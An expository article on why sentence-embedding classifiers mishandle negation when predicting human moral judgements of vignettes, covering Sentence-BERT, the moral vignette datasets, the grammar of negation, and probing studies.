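# Negation in Sentence Embedding Classifiers and Its Effect on Moral Judgement Prediction

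## How sentence embeddings are used to predict moral judgement

Moral judgement prediction is the task of estimating, from a short description of what somebody did, how other people would judge it. The data come from psychologists, who write one-sentence descriptions of conduct, called moral vignettes, and record volunteers' verdicts on them. A program trained on these records can predict a verdict for a vignette that nobody has rated.

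Many programs that predict moral judgement turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and apply a simple statistical rule to those numbers. Negation is a possible source of error because a single "not" can turn a kind act into an unkind one. The prediction will reflect this only if the "not" changes the numbers and the rule responds to that change.

*Contextualized moral inference* (Xie, Hirst and Xu, 2020) names negation as a common source of error in its classifier but does not investigate it further. The classifier labelled the vignette "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" charitable and "Holding back snide comments you have for a team member" unfriendly. The paper's encoder is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures below are out of date, but the method is still a good one to learn from because each step is simple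 enough to follow by hand.

### From a sentence to a label

The program first cuts the vignette about service into tokens, the units that a language model works with. Each token is a common word or a fragment of a rare one. The standard tokeniser for BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, splits "isn't" at the apostrophe, so part of the negation becomes a separate token, "t".

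BERT then gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers (768 in the smaller of its two original sizes), and revises it layer by layer. At every layer, a token's new vector is computed from its own vector and those of the other tokens in the sentence. By the last layer, the vector for "offering" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Researchers call such vectors contextualised. Older word vectors, such as GloVe (2014), give "offering" the same numbers in every sentence.

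A sentence of fifteen tokens now has fifteen vectors, and a sentence of eight has eight. Pooling reduces them to one. The usual method is to take the mean: if the token vectors are t₁ to tₙ, the sentence embedding is

h = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

so that every sentence, long or short, ends up as one list of the same length. A model that takes in a sentence and returns h is an encoder.

Averaging BERT's outputs gives rather poor sentence embeddings, because BERT's original training never used the average. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) addressed this in *Sentence-BERT*, the encoder that Xie, Hirst and Xu used. They continued BERT's training on about a million sentence pairs from natural language inference, a task in which people have marked whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. The encoder turns the two sentences into embeddings u and v. A small classifier takes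 u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v| and predicts one of the three labels, and its errors are used to adjust the encoder's weights. After training, the classifier is discarded and the encoder is kept. Contradictions sometimes depend on a "not", so this training put at least some pressure on the encoder to register negation, though only testing can show whether it was enough.

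Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, describe the outcome of this kind of training as a space in which each sentence is a point and sentences of similar meaning lie in the same region. The standard measure of closeness in such a space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two phrases can have a high cosine without agreeing. For example, "offering service" and "not offering service" are about the same thing, and the formula doesn't require their cosine to be low.

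So much for the encoder. The label comes from a separate classifier, in the simplest case logistic regression. For each category c the classifier holds a list of weights w_c, as long as the embedding, and one extra number b_c. The score for the category is

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

and the probability of category c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all categories k. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Because each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, logistic regression counts as a linear classifier. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the probabilities of the correct labels are high on the labelled examples.

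During that training the encoder's own weights stay as they were, which is what researchers mean by a frozen encoder. This has an advantage with small datasets, because a few hundred vignettes are far too few to train a language model but enough to fit a modest set of weights. The price is that the classifier has nothing to work with except h. If two vignettes have nearly the same embedding, only a very particular set of weights will separate them. (Some systems do without a trained classifier and read a moral score from a single direction in the embedding space.)

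A classifier can memorise its training examples, so a fair test needs vignettes that were not among them. Xie, Hirst and Xu used five-fold cross-validation, in which they divided each dataset into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. With 500 vignettes, each round trains on 400 and tests on 100, and every vignette receives one prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.

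Researchers still train supervised classifiers on fixed representations and human labels, though they have moved on from the models of 2020, and the method does not require text. *Visual moral inference and communication* (2025) describes supervised models that predict people's moral ratings of photographs, with the aim of analysing images in news articles. Photographs have no word for "not", so negation enters only when someone describes in a sentence what was there or what did not happen. One of the three datasets from 2020 was created this way.

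### What people judged, and what the labels mean

The largest of the datasets, and the source of both misclassified vignettes, is a list of 500 behaviours that Chadwick and colleagues published in 2006. It covers five character traits, each with a positive and a negative pole, which makes ten categories, such as charitable and uncharitable, cooperative and uncooperative, and friendly and unfriendly. Each label therefore identifies both the trait that a behaviour bears on and its moral polarity, meaning whether people consider the behaviour good or bad. Negation mostly affects polarity, since offering service and refusing it are both about charity.

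The other two datasets have no such second piece. Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, wrote 132 scenarios based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral intuitions fall into a few families: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which was added later. Every scenario opens with "You see" and is 14 to 17 words long. About 30 people rated how wrong each act was and chose the main reason it was wrong. Clifford and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least 60 per cent of raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 per cent chose any other single one. Apart from 16 control items about odd but harmless behaviour, such as drinking coffee from a spoon, every scenario describes a violation. They state that they left out moral praise and moral character, and they cite the Chadwick list as an example of work on character.

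McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) thought that moral psychology relied too heavily on text, so they collected video clips for the *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*. They recruited 175 people online to search YouTube for clips of moral transgressions and explicitly told them that praiseworthy acts did not qualify. After sorting 742 submissions and adding some clips of their own, they showed 93 videos to 575 raters and kept 69. Their published table describes each clip in one sentence, such as "A man steals a bike", and a text classifier can use these descriptions as vignettes.

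Two features of this third set affect what its accuracy figures mean. First, the raters judged a film, in which they saw faces and heard tones of voice, while the classifier gets only a one-sentence description. Second, the labels are unreliable. McCurrie and colleagues computed a uniqueness score for each clip, which is the percentage of raters who chose the clip's assigned foundation minus the percentage who chose any other. Of the 64 clips assigned to one of the five main foundations, 14 have a negative score, including all four under sanctity, which means more raters chose another foundation than the assigned one. The clip described as "A basketball player yells at his coaches" has a score of 3, close to an even split. McCurrie and colleagues assign it to authority, but Xie, Hirst and Xu list it under loyalty.

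The two foundation-based sets are not entirely independent of each other. McCurrie and colleagues gave many of their searchers existing text vignettes as prompts, some of them drawn from the scenarios of Clifford and colleagues. As a result, some items are very similar. Both sets include a teacher hitting a student with a ruler, and both include a player yelling at his coach, in soccer in one set and basketball in the other. Success on both sets is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than success on two independent sets would be.

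These two sets provide very little evidence about negation because explicit negation is rare in them. Of the 99 scenarios by Clifford and colleagues that belong to the five main foundations, three contain "didn't", "never" or "none". Of the 64 descriptions by McCurrie and colleagues, two contain a plain negative. One describes some men who "wont" date a girl because of her weight, and the other a person "not hired for a job because of their ethnicity". Even if a classifier got every one of these wrong because of the negation, its accuracy would fall by only about three percentage points on either set.

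The labels matter more because they identify the value at stake but not whether the act upheld it, since nearly everything in both sets is a violation. The scenario in which a retired general says he would never buy an American product is a loyalty violation. Without "never", it would not be a violation, but none of the five categories stands for loyal conduct, so no label would be correct. Five of the 17 authority scenarios by Clifford and colleagues involve someone ignoring, refusing or disobeying an instruction. A classifier that treats "refusing" as a keyword for authority will do well on these without understanding that the word reverses meaning. Of the three datasets, only the Chadwick behaviours have labels that record polarity, so a missed "not" can produce the opposite verdict only there.

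### The accuracies, and what to compare them with

Xie, Hirst and Xu compared five ways of turning a vignette into numbers, combining each with four classifiers. The five included Sentence-BERT, the average of the vignette's word vectors, the vector of its root verb alone, and features based on the emotional colouring of its words. They concluded that the contextualised representation performed substantially better than the alternatives. The table gives the figures for Sentence-BERT with logistic regression, next to the score from always choosing the largest category.

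| Vignettes | Items | Categories | Sentence-BERT with logistic regression | Always naming the largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick behaviours | 500 | 10 | 51.8% | 10% if the categories are of equal size |
| Clifford and colleagues | 132, of which 99 in the five main foundations | 5 | 65.8% | 32.3% ("care", 32 of 99) |
| McCurrie and colleagues | 69, of which 64 in the five main foundations | 5 | 49.2% | 37.5% ("care", 24 of 64) |

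The last column is needed because the paper gives the chance level as 10 per cent for all three datasets, which is right for ten equally common categories. With five categories, random guessing would score 20 per cent, and always answering "care", by far the largest foundation in both of the smaller datasets, could score a third or more. The result on the film descriptions looks weak by comparison. The classifier got about 31 of the 64 items right (49.2 per cent), while always answering "care" would get 24 right. On a sample this small, a difference of seven or eight items is close to what chance could produce.

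The Chadwick result is more solid. About 259 of 500 answers were correct, where guessing would give about 50, so the embeddings clearly contain a good deal of information about which trait a behaviour displays and which pole it falls on. The figure for the scenarios by Clifford and colleagues is probably high partly because they had excluded every scenario on which people disagreed much, whereas McCurrie and colleagues kept clips on which their raters disagreed.

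On the Clifford set, averaged GloVe vectors scored 32.32 per cent, which matches the share of scenarios labelled "care" (32 of 99) to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that the classifier gave one answer throughout. Every scenario begins with the same two words and has nearly the same length, so the averages lie close together, and a conservative classifier with only some 80 training examples may pick the most frequent label each time. If so, the jump from 32 to 66 per cent compares a working classifier with one that had failed to learn, and is little help in explaining why Sentence-BERT did better. The gain could come from a sharper representation of the topic, with no contribution from word order or negation.

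### What the simpler representations lose

Averaged word vectors and root verbs have a defect that no amount of training data can fix, and it is easy to prove for negation.

Averaging word vectors discards word order. The phrases "not cruel but kind" and "not kind but cruel" contain the same four words, so their averages are identical, and any classifier based on these averages must give both phrases the same label. The averages lose the scope of the negation, meaning the part of the sentence that "not" applies to.

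With a linear classifier, the problem is more fundamental and appears even when the word order is not in doubt. If the classifier labels conduct as good or bad and the embedding is an average of fixed word vectors, each word contributes a fixed number to the verdict, g(word) = w · x + b, where x is the word's vector. The sentence's score is the average of these numbers, so the verdict is "good" if their sum is above zero and "bad" if it is below.

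Suppose the classifier correctly gives "helping a stranger" a positive sum and "hurting a stranger" a negative one. Adding "not" to either phrase adds the same number, g(not), to its sum. This number would have to be negative to turn "not helping a stranger" into bad conduct, and positive to turn "not hurting a stranger" into good conduct. Whatever weights the training finds, "not" pushes every sum in the same direction, so the classifier can't get both negated phrases right. This is true even if people see "not hurting a stranger" as neutral, because its sum would still have to increase while the sum for "not helping a stranger" would have to decrease.

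A more flexible classifier can avoid this problem because it does not have to add up separate contributions, but it still cannot distinguish two sentences made of the same words.

Representing a sentence by its root verb alone works worse. The root is the word on which all the others depend grammatically, and in the vignette about service it is "offering". "Not" depends on it and so is dropped. "Not offering service" therefore has exactly the same representation as "offering service" and "offering an insult". In the second misclassified vignette the root is "holding", so the representation omits both the "back" that makes it an act of restraint and the snide comments.

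Sentence-BERT also averages word vectors, but none of this carries over to it directly, because a nearby "not" has already changed the vectors for "offering" and "service" before they are averaged. Adding "not" can therefore shift the embedding in different directions in different sentences. The architecture can handle negation correctly but is not guaranteed to, and the two misclassified vignettes made Xie, Hirst and Xu suspect that something was wrong.

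### Two misclassified vignettes

"Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" contains two negation cues (expressions of negation). "Not" applies to the offer of service and makes the behaviour uncharitable. "Isn't" describes how the customer is dressed and does not affect whether they are served. The classifier identified the right trait but the wrong pole, labelling the behaviour charitable. That label would be correct without "Not", because the sentence would then describe serving a badly dressed customer.

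The same mistake could also have occurred because the two cues cancelled out, as they would for a reader who took "not … isn't" as a double negative. It is impossible to tell from the label alone whether the classifier missed the negation or misjudged its scope.

"Holding back snide comments you have for a team member" contains no "not", but "holding back" implies that the person kept quiet. People classed the behaviour as cooperative, while the classifier labelled it unfriendly. As with the first vignette, the classifier's answer fits the sentence without its negation cue, since making snide comments to a colleague is unfriendly. But even if the classifier had recognised the negation and reversed its answer to "friendly", it would have corrected only the moral polarity. The answer would still have counted as an error because the dataset's label is "cooperative", even though many people would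 find "friendly" a sensible description of this restraint.

These two cases are weaker evidence than their vividness suggests. The classifier was 51.8 per cent accurate, so it got about 241 of the 500 Chadwick behaviours wrong. If negation made no difference, we would still expect it to get about 24 of every 50 vignettes with a negation cue wrong. Xie, Hirst and Xu call negation a common cause of error, but they don't report how many negated vignettes are among the errors or among the correct answers. Both counts are needed to support the claim.

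The first error, which has the right trait but the wrong pole, is weaker evidence than it looks. If errors fell at random among the nine wrong categories, only one in nine would land on the opposite pole, but that is not a fair baseline because opposite moral categories share a subject and so tend to be neighbours. Park and colleagues measured something close to this with a different encoder and different text. They took about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with the five moral foundations, each divided into a virtue and a vice, and trained sentence embeddings on 90 per cent of them. They then computed the average cosine similarity between the training tweets in each pair of categories. The training explicitly pushed some opposites apart, and it succeeded in making virtues on the whole more like other virtues than like vices. Even so, the vice most similar to each of the five virtues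 was its own opposite. On a scale where 100 would mean identical direction, tweets about fairness had an average similarity of 34.6 with tweets about cheating and 12.7 with tweets about harm. For care, the figures were 27.6 with harm and 4.7 with cheating.

Park and colleagues computed these figures on the tweets they had trained on, so the numbers do not transfer to the Chadwick vignettes, but the pattern probably does. When a classifier has low confidence about an uncharitable act, for whatever reason, it is fairly likely to label the act "charitable" even if the sentence contains no negation. The same closeness would also make negation a hazard, because a "not" that moved the embedding only slightly would leave it on the wrong side of a nearby boundary. Both accounts predict the error that Xie, Hirst and Xu observed. To choose between them, one would have to remove the "Not" from the vignette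 about service, rerun the classifier and see whether the label changes.

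## Kinds of negation and the moral label each should produce

Removing the "Not" from the vignette about service is an informative test only if we know what the label should be before and after. In this case we do, because turning a customer away is uncharitable and serving one is not. The correct label for "Not insulting a colleague" is less clear. Insulting a colleague is plainly bad, but not insulting one is hardly worth remarking on, so labelling it good is arguably a mistake too. How negation should change a moral label depends partly on grammar and partly on how people judge not doing something.

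### The forms that negation takes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes negation as first of all a relation between expressions whose meanings are in some way opposed. English has many ways to express this relation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) takes four of them from a standard grammar of English. The examples below apply the paper's definitions to moral conduct.

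| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | The negation belongs grammatically to the verb | "He did not help his neighbour" |
| Absolute | A word such as "no", "nobody", "nothing" or "never" is negative in itself | "He helped nobody" |
| Affixal | A prefix or suffix such as "un-", "in-" or "-less" carries the negation | "He was unhelpful" |
| Lexical | An antonym or another word with a negative meaning replaces the main verb | "He refused to help" |

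None of the four sentences describes somebody helping, but they don't all warrant the same moral judgement. "Did not help" could describe a man who was at work when his neighbour needed him. "Refused to help" means that he had the chance and turned it down, which is worse. "Unhelpful" describes his manner or character, and would also fit a man who helped a little, but grudgingly.

A negation cue can be a word, a phrase or an affix, so a program that looks only for "not" will miss most distinct cues. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 cues: 167 words with a negative affix, 36 other single words such as "without" and "forbid", and 11 phrases such as "no longer". "Not" is by far the most common single word, accounting for about 42 per cent of the single-word cases in the paper's Wikipedia data. The affixal cases are spread over many words, and the most frequent,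 "unable", accounts for only a tenth of them.

Conversely, some words look negative but aren't. In *Annotation of negation cues and their scope*, Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans (2011) wrote guidelines for marking negation by hand in two Sherlock Holmes stories, and warned annotators about several such words. "Unspoken" means understood without words, which is more than "not spoken". Somebody who "could not help asking" did ask, and somebody who "would talk of nothing but art" talked about art. By the same logic, a man who could not help laughing at a funeral did laugh, and a classifier that reversed its moral label whenever it found "not" would wrongly label his behaviour acceptable.

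### Verbs that imply that something did not happen

"Holding back", the cue in the vignette about snide comments, resembles the implicative verbs described in *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (Karttunen, 1971). "Manage" is implicative because anyone who asserts that John managed to do something ought to believe that he did it. "Fail", "neglect", "avoid", "refrain" and "forget to" are negative implicatives. Anyone who asserts that John avoided the traffic ought to believe that he didn't get caught in it. Negating the sentence reverses this implication, so if John didn't avoid the traffic, he got caught in it.

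Not every verb of this sort works in both directions. Karttunen (2012), in *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives*, sorted them by what follows from the plain sentence and what follows from its negation:

| Verb | "She … help" | "She did not … help" |
|---|---|---|
| manage to, remember to | She helped | She did not help |
| fail to, neglect to, forget to | She did not help | She helped |
| refuse to | She did not help | Leaves it open |
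| hesitate to | Leaves it open | She helped |

"Refrain from" and "avoid" behave like "fail to", but take an "-ing" form. When several of these expressions occur together, the reader works from the outside in, as in Karttunen's example "Kim almost failed to remember to eat breakfast". "Almost" means that Kim did not fail to remember, and so Kim ate. Without "almost", the sentence would mean that Kim did not eat breakfast. A classifier that counted negative words would have to count "almost" as one of them here.

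The gaps in the table matter for moral labels because readers tend to fill them. "He did not refuse to help" usually suggests that he helped, but the sentence does not strictly mean this, since a speaker can add "but he never turned up" without contradiction. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an invited inference. Two careful raters could therefore label this vignette differently, depending on whether they draw the inference.

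Some sentences are ambiguous. As Karttunen points out, "Ed did not wait to call for help" can mean that Ed called at once or that he left without calling. The first reading reflects well on Ed and the second reflects badly on him, but the sentence alone doesn't show which is right.

Knowing whether an event took place is not enough to determine the moral verdict. "He failed to poison his uncle" and "He refrained from poisoning his uncle" both imply that he didn't poison his uncle. But the first, with "failed" in the sense of "did not succeed", describes an attempted murder, while the second describes a man who decided against it. "Forgot to" implies that the person had meant to do the thing. The event didn't happen in any of these cases, so the blame depends on what the verb adds about intention and effort.

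"Hold back" is not in Karttunen's tables, and it differs from "refrain", which takes a verb ("refrain from making comments") that names the act that did not occur. In the vignette, "holding back" takes a noun, "snide comments", and the reader has to supply the act of making them. The instructions by Morante and colleagues cover "She failed to follow the rules", where the missing act is explicit, but exclude expressions of mere absence, such as fears that a cry of pain has "blown to the winds". "Holding back snide comments" lies somewhere between the two. Someone searching for negated vignettes by known cues would probably miss it.

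### What the negation applies to

To find the scope of a cue, Morante and colleagues suggest rewriting the sentence so that it starts with "it is not the case that" and seeing what has to follow. In the vignette about service, the first cue, "Not", gives "It is not the case that you offer service to someone who isn't dressed up to par", so its scope is everything after "Not". The second cue, "isn't", gives only "someone of whom it is not the case that they are dressed up to par", so its scope is the description of the customer.

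Removing the cues one at a time shows that they affect the verdict differently. Only the first verdict in this table comes from the dataset; the others are the ones people would probably give.

| Version | Does the customer get service? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par | No | Uncharitable |
| Offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par | Yes | Charitable |
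| Not offering service to someone who is dressed up to par | No | Uncharitable |
| Offering service to someone who is dressed up to par | Yes | Ordinary business |

"Isn't" does affect the verdict a little, since it supplies the motive for turning the customer away and makes serving them a small kindness.

Two negations don't always cancel out. In "not unusual" they do, because "not" negates the property that "un-" has already negated. In the vignette, "isn't" also falls within the scope of "Not", but the two don't cancel, because "isn't" helps to identify the customer and doesn't negate the act. To tell whether two negations cancel, a program therefore has to identify what each one negates. Counting cues isn't enough, and neither is checking whether one falls within the scope of another.

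Software has long been worse at marking the scope of a negation than at spotting the cue. *SEM 2012 Shared Task (Morante and Blanco, 2012) reports a competition in which systems marked up negation in two further Holmes stories. Among systems restricted to the organisers' own annotations, the best score for finding cues was about 92, where 100 is perfect. The best score was in the low seventies for marking the whole scope correctly, and about 58 for getting the cue, the scope and the negated event all right. The systems are old and the text is Victorian and Edwardian fiction, so only the order of difficulty matters here.

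Within the scope of a negation, the speaker often means to deny only one element, called the focus, and the rest still holds. Morante and Blanco give the example of a government that didn't release its UFO files until 2008. The government did release them, so the negation applies only to the time before 2008. In the same way, "He did not apologise until his manager ordered him to" describes a man who apologised, but late and under pressure. Neither "good" nor "bad" describes him well.

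### Opposites with room between them

Once a reader has found the cue, scope and focus of a negation, the next difficulty is that "opposite" has two meanings in logic. The handbook chapter *Negation and Opposition* sets out the distinction, which goes back to Aristotle. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "She was kind" and "She was not kind" are contradictories. "She was kind" and "She was cruel" are contraries, because she may have been neither.

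The labels in the Chadwick dataset are contraries, so an act that isn't "charitable" isn't necessarily "uncharitable". Most of what people do in a day, such as buying bread or waiting for a bus, is neither. The same holds for friendly and unfriendly, and for cooperative and uncooperative. The ten categories that Xie and colleagues used have no place for conduct in between, so a classifier has to assign a positive or negative label even where people would assign neither.

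Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between contradictories and contraries. Horn's *On the contrary* examines a tendency to strengthen a contradictory into a contrary wherever possible. "That was not nice" literally allows that the remark was neutral, but people normally take it to mean that the remark was nasty. Human raters may therefore label a vignette that contains "not kind" as "unkind", which is reasonable even though "unkind" does not follow logically from "not kind".

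The meaning of a statement about duty also depends on whether "not" applies to the obligation or to the act. "You are not obliged to give to this charity" leaves you free to give or not. "You are obliged not to give to this charity" uses nearly the same words but imposes a duty not to give, perhaps because the charity is a front for fraud. In English, word order often doesn't show which meaning is intended. For example, "You are not supposed to tell her" nearly always means that you are supposed not to tell her.

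"Should" and "should not" are contraries too. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), Elkins and Chun use the case of a hospital that might override a patient's refusal of treatment. Someone who rejects the claim that the hospital should not override the refusal has said only that overriding is not forbidden, not that the hospital should do it. This distinction matters when researchers score a language model's answers to such questions.

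### Does negating an act reverse its moral polarity?

A programmer would be most tempted to handle negation with a rule that flips the label of the original act. The argument for this rule has three premises.

1. Every act is either good or bad.
2. Adding "not" to the description of an act gives a description on which the act does not take place.
3. If an act is good, leaving it undone is bad, and if an act is bad, leaving it undone is good.

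It would follow that adding "not" to a vignette always reverses its moral polarity.

The first premise is false because good and bad are contraries. Restricting the rule to acts that people consider good or bad could repair it, and the datasets from moral psychology consist almost entirely of such acts. The second premise holds for simple sentences, provided that the cue applies to the act and the focus isn't on some detail. The argument fails at the third premise. Four examples show this, each with the verdict that ordinary moral opinion would probably give.

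| Act | Verdict on doing it | Verdict on not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone | Good | Anything from neutral to very bad, depending on the need and the relationship |
| Insulting a colleague | Bad | Usually neutral |
| Killing someone | Very bad | Neutral; it is the least that anyone expects |
| Donating a kidney to a stranger | Very good | Neutral; hardly anyone does it |

Only the first row gives the clean reversal that the rule predicts, and only under certain conditions. For example, it is terrible to walk past a child drowning in shallow water, but not to walk past a man struggling slightly with his shopping, even though carrying his bags would have been kind.

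The rule would give absurd results on a numerical scale, where it would turn a very bad score into an equally good one. Most people would place killing further from neutral than donating a kidney. Reversing the score for killing would therefore rate "not killing anyone", something nearly everyone does, as better than donating a kidney.

The unevenness arises because people measure conduct against what was owed. Everyone owes it to others not to kill or insult them, so refraining only meets the standard. Most good acts go beyond what anyone could demand, and philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Omitting one breaks no obligation. The omission becomes blameworthy when the act was owed because of a promise, a job, a family tie or an emergency that only one person can deal with. This is also why the reversal works so well for the vignette about service. A business open to the public is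 expected to serve the public, and poor clothes are a weak reason for an exception.

Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in people's judgements. Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp (2009), in *Proscriptive versus prescriptive morality*, distinguished rules about what we should not do from rules about what we should do. Across seven studies, people regarded prohibitions as strict and mandatory and positive rules as more discretionary. They assigned more blame for breaking a prohibition than for neglecting a positive rule, and more credit for following a positive rule than for observing a prohibition. Vignettes about "helping" and "insulting" should therefore lie towards the ends of the scale, and those about "not helping" and "not insulting" nearer the middle.

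Research on omissions supports the same conclusion. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people stories in which somebody caused harm either by acting or by letting it happen, with the same intention and the same result. In one, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a certain salad dressing will do it. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. People often judged the silence less immoral than the recommendation, but not innocent, so "did not warn him" still describes a bad act. Flipping the label of "warned him" would correctly mark the silence as bad, but would probably overstate how bad it was.

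### Why restraint can earn credit

The snide comments seem to contradict all this. Refraining from a wrong is supposed to be neutral, but the dataset labels holding back such comments as "cooperative", which is positive.

The wording is the likely explanation. "Snide comments you have for a team member" implies that the comments already exist, at least in the speaker's head, and "holding back" suggests some effort to keep them there. "Not making snide comments to a team member" would describe the same silence without the temptation, and would fit someone who was fond of the team member. People plausibly give credit for overcoming an impulse, which the second description doesn't include. The reason for the restraint should also matter. If the vignette added "because the boss is in the room", much of the credit would disappear.

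This is an interpretation of a single vignette, and the dataset has no version without the temptation for comparison. Another possible explanation, a more mundane one, is that there was no neutral label, so a mildly creditable silence and a very creditable one would get the same label.

A flipping rule also could not have produced "cooperative", since it would only turn "unfriendly" into "friendly". Here negation changed both the trait and its polarity, presumably because the other person is on the same team.

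### What happens when people rate negated phrases

Researchers who study sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) met the same problem earlier and have more data on it. Their simplest rule reversed the score, so if "good" scored +3, "not good" scored −3. This gives bad results for strong words, because "not excellent" is a much milder criticism than "atrocious".

*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) replaced reversal with a shift. On its scale from −5 to +5, negation moves a word four points towards the opposite side. "Terrific" goes from +5 to +1 when negated, and "terrible" from −5 to −1. Neither crosses zero, which fits a sentence like "She's not terrific but not terrible either". A weaker word at +2 moves to −2, the same result as reversal. The two rules agree at ±2 and differ most at the extremes, which is where killing and kidney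 donation fall on the moral scale.

The shift is still a rule that researchers devised, and it too fits people's ratings poorly. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) tested both rules in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, using phrases from film reviews that people had rated with and without a negation. Predictions were poor under both rules, improved when each negating word had its own effect, and improved again when the model also took account of the phrase being negated. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected ratings for single words and for phrases that combined them with a negation or another modifier. They too found that the effect depended on both the negating word and the word it negated.

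These ratings measure how pleasant or favourable a phrase sounds, which need not match the moral verdict. "Not donating a kidney" might sound faintly negative and still deserve no blame. Moral vignettes should be harder to handle by rule than these phrases, because the verdict also depends on what was owed, and a rater often has to infer that from a single noun such as "customer" or "team member".

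A mechanical rule is much easier to defend for factual statements than for moral vignettes. Truong and colleagues tested encoders on statements from biomedical literature and assigned a score of −1 to every pair of a statement and its negation. A claim about a drug and its denial can't both be true, so the pair can be scored without human raters. But a moral vignette and its negation can both be neutral, or one can be very bad and the other only acceptable.

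Gold labels, the reference answers used to score a classifier, must come from annotators who have read the negated vignette itself. The annotators also need a "neither" option or a scale with a midpoint. Otherwise, "not insulting a colleague" has to count as friendly or unfriendly, and a classifier can lose marks over a distinction the annotators never made.

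## Whether an embedding records negation at all

A classifier that works on frozen embeddings can respond to the "not" in a vignette only if the embedding contains some trace of it, however carefully people label the vignette. Researchers' frequent remark that embeddings ignore negation conflates two questions that have different answers. The first is whether a sentence and its negation lie close together, which cosine similarity measures. The second is whether a program can tell the two apart, which researchers test by training a probe.

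A probe is a simple classifier trained only to show what an embedding contains. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) gives the example of tense. Researchers freeze an encoder trained for another task, then train a classifier to predict the tense of a sentence from its embedding. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the embeddings contain information about tense. Failure is less conclusive. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) points out that a linear probe sets only a lower limit on what an embedding contains, because a more flexible classifier might recover more.

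### Word predictions that hardly changed

Doubts about negation began with tests of how BERT predicts missing words. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT simple sentences with the last word missing, such as "A hammer is an …", and compared the probability of a true completion with that of a false one. BERT gave the higher probability to the true completion in every affirmative sentence. In every negated version, such as "A hammer is not an …", it still gave the higher probability to the category that fit the affirmative sentence, which was now the false completion.

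The same paper reports a less often quoted result for sentences that somebody might actually write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …". The larger BERT favoured the true completion in all the negated cases, and the smaller one in 87.5 per cent. For the simple sentences, BERT had few examples to learn from, because people rarely have a reason to write that a hammer is not an insect. Both sets are tiny, with 72 simple sentences and 16 natural ones.

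Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a far larger test, with 42,867 negated sentences. They inserted a negation into fill-in-the-blank questions about facts and compared how five models ranked the candidate words before and after. The correlation between the two rankings was mostly above 0.85. "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" both produced "fly". As a check, they also changed the subject of the question (from "Einstein was born in …" to "Newton was born in …"), and in most of their datasets this altered the ranking more than adding a negation did.

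Even so, BERT treated the negated questions differently from the originals. Its larger version kept the same first choice for at most 54 per cent of the questions from any one source, and for fewer than 1 per cent in one source. The high correlations cover the whole list of candidate words, most of which fit neither the original question nor the negated one.

Predicting a missing word is also only an indirect test of what BERT's vectors contain, because BERT was trained to predict likely words, and the likeliest word after "Birds cannot" may not make a true sentence. Kassner and Schütze showed how much the task matters by training a BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorised about 90 per cent of the training facts but completed only 20 per cent of new sentences correctly. When they trained it further to classify sentences as true or false, it classified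 every new sentence correctly. That further training changed BERT's weights, so the result shows that such a model can learn negation, but not whether a frozen model already records it.

### Why opposites end up close together

The usual explanation is that language models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites appear in similar surroundings. Almost anything that can follow "He was kind to" can also follow "He was cruel to", so "kind" and "cruel" receive similar vectors. Truong and colleagues describe text encoders as insensitive to antonyms as well as to negation. Kassner and Schütze suspected a second cause, that negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in training text.

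Modern sentence encoders go through a further stage, contrastive training, in which they learn to place chosen pairs of sentences close together and others far apart. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, argues that this stage makes the problem worse, because the chosen pairs are typically about the same topic, such as a title and its article or a query and a document that answers it. By that standard, "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" match closely.

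One objection is that some encoders are trained on contradictions. Sentence-BERT's training pairs included them, and it could not have learned to label them without registering some difference. There is evidence that encoders of this kind record negation. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) reports a competition between sentence encoders for natural language inference, in which the organisers generated sentences that varied in subject, tense and negation. The embeddings of two sentences had clearly higher cosine similarity when both contained a negation or neither did.

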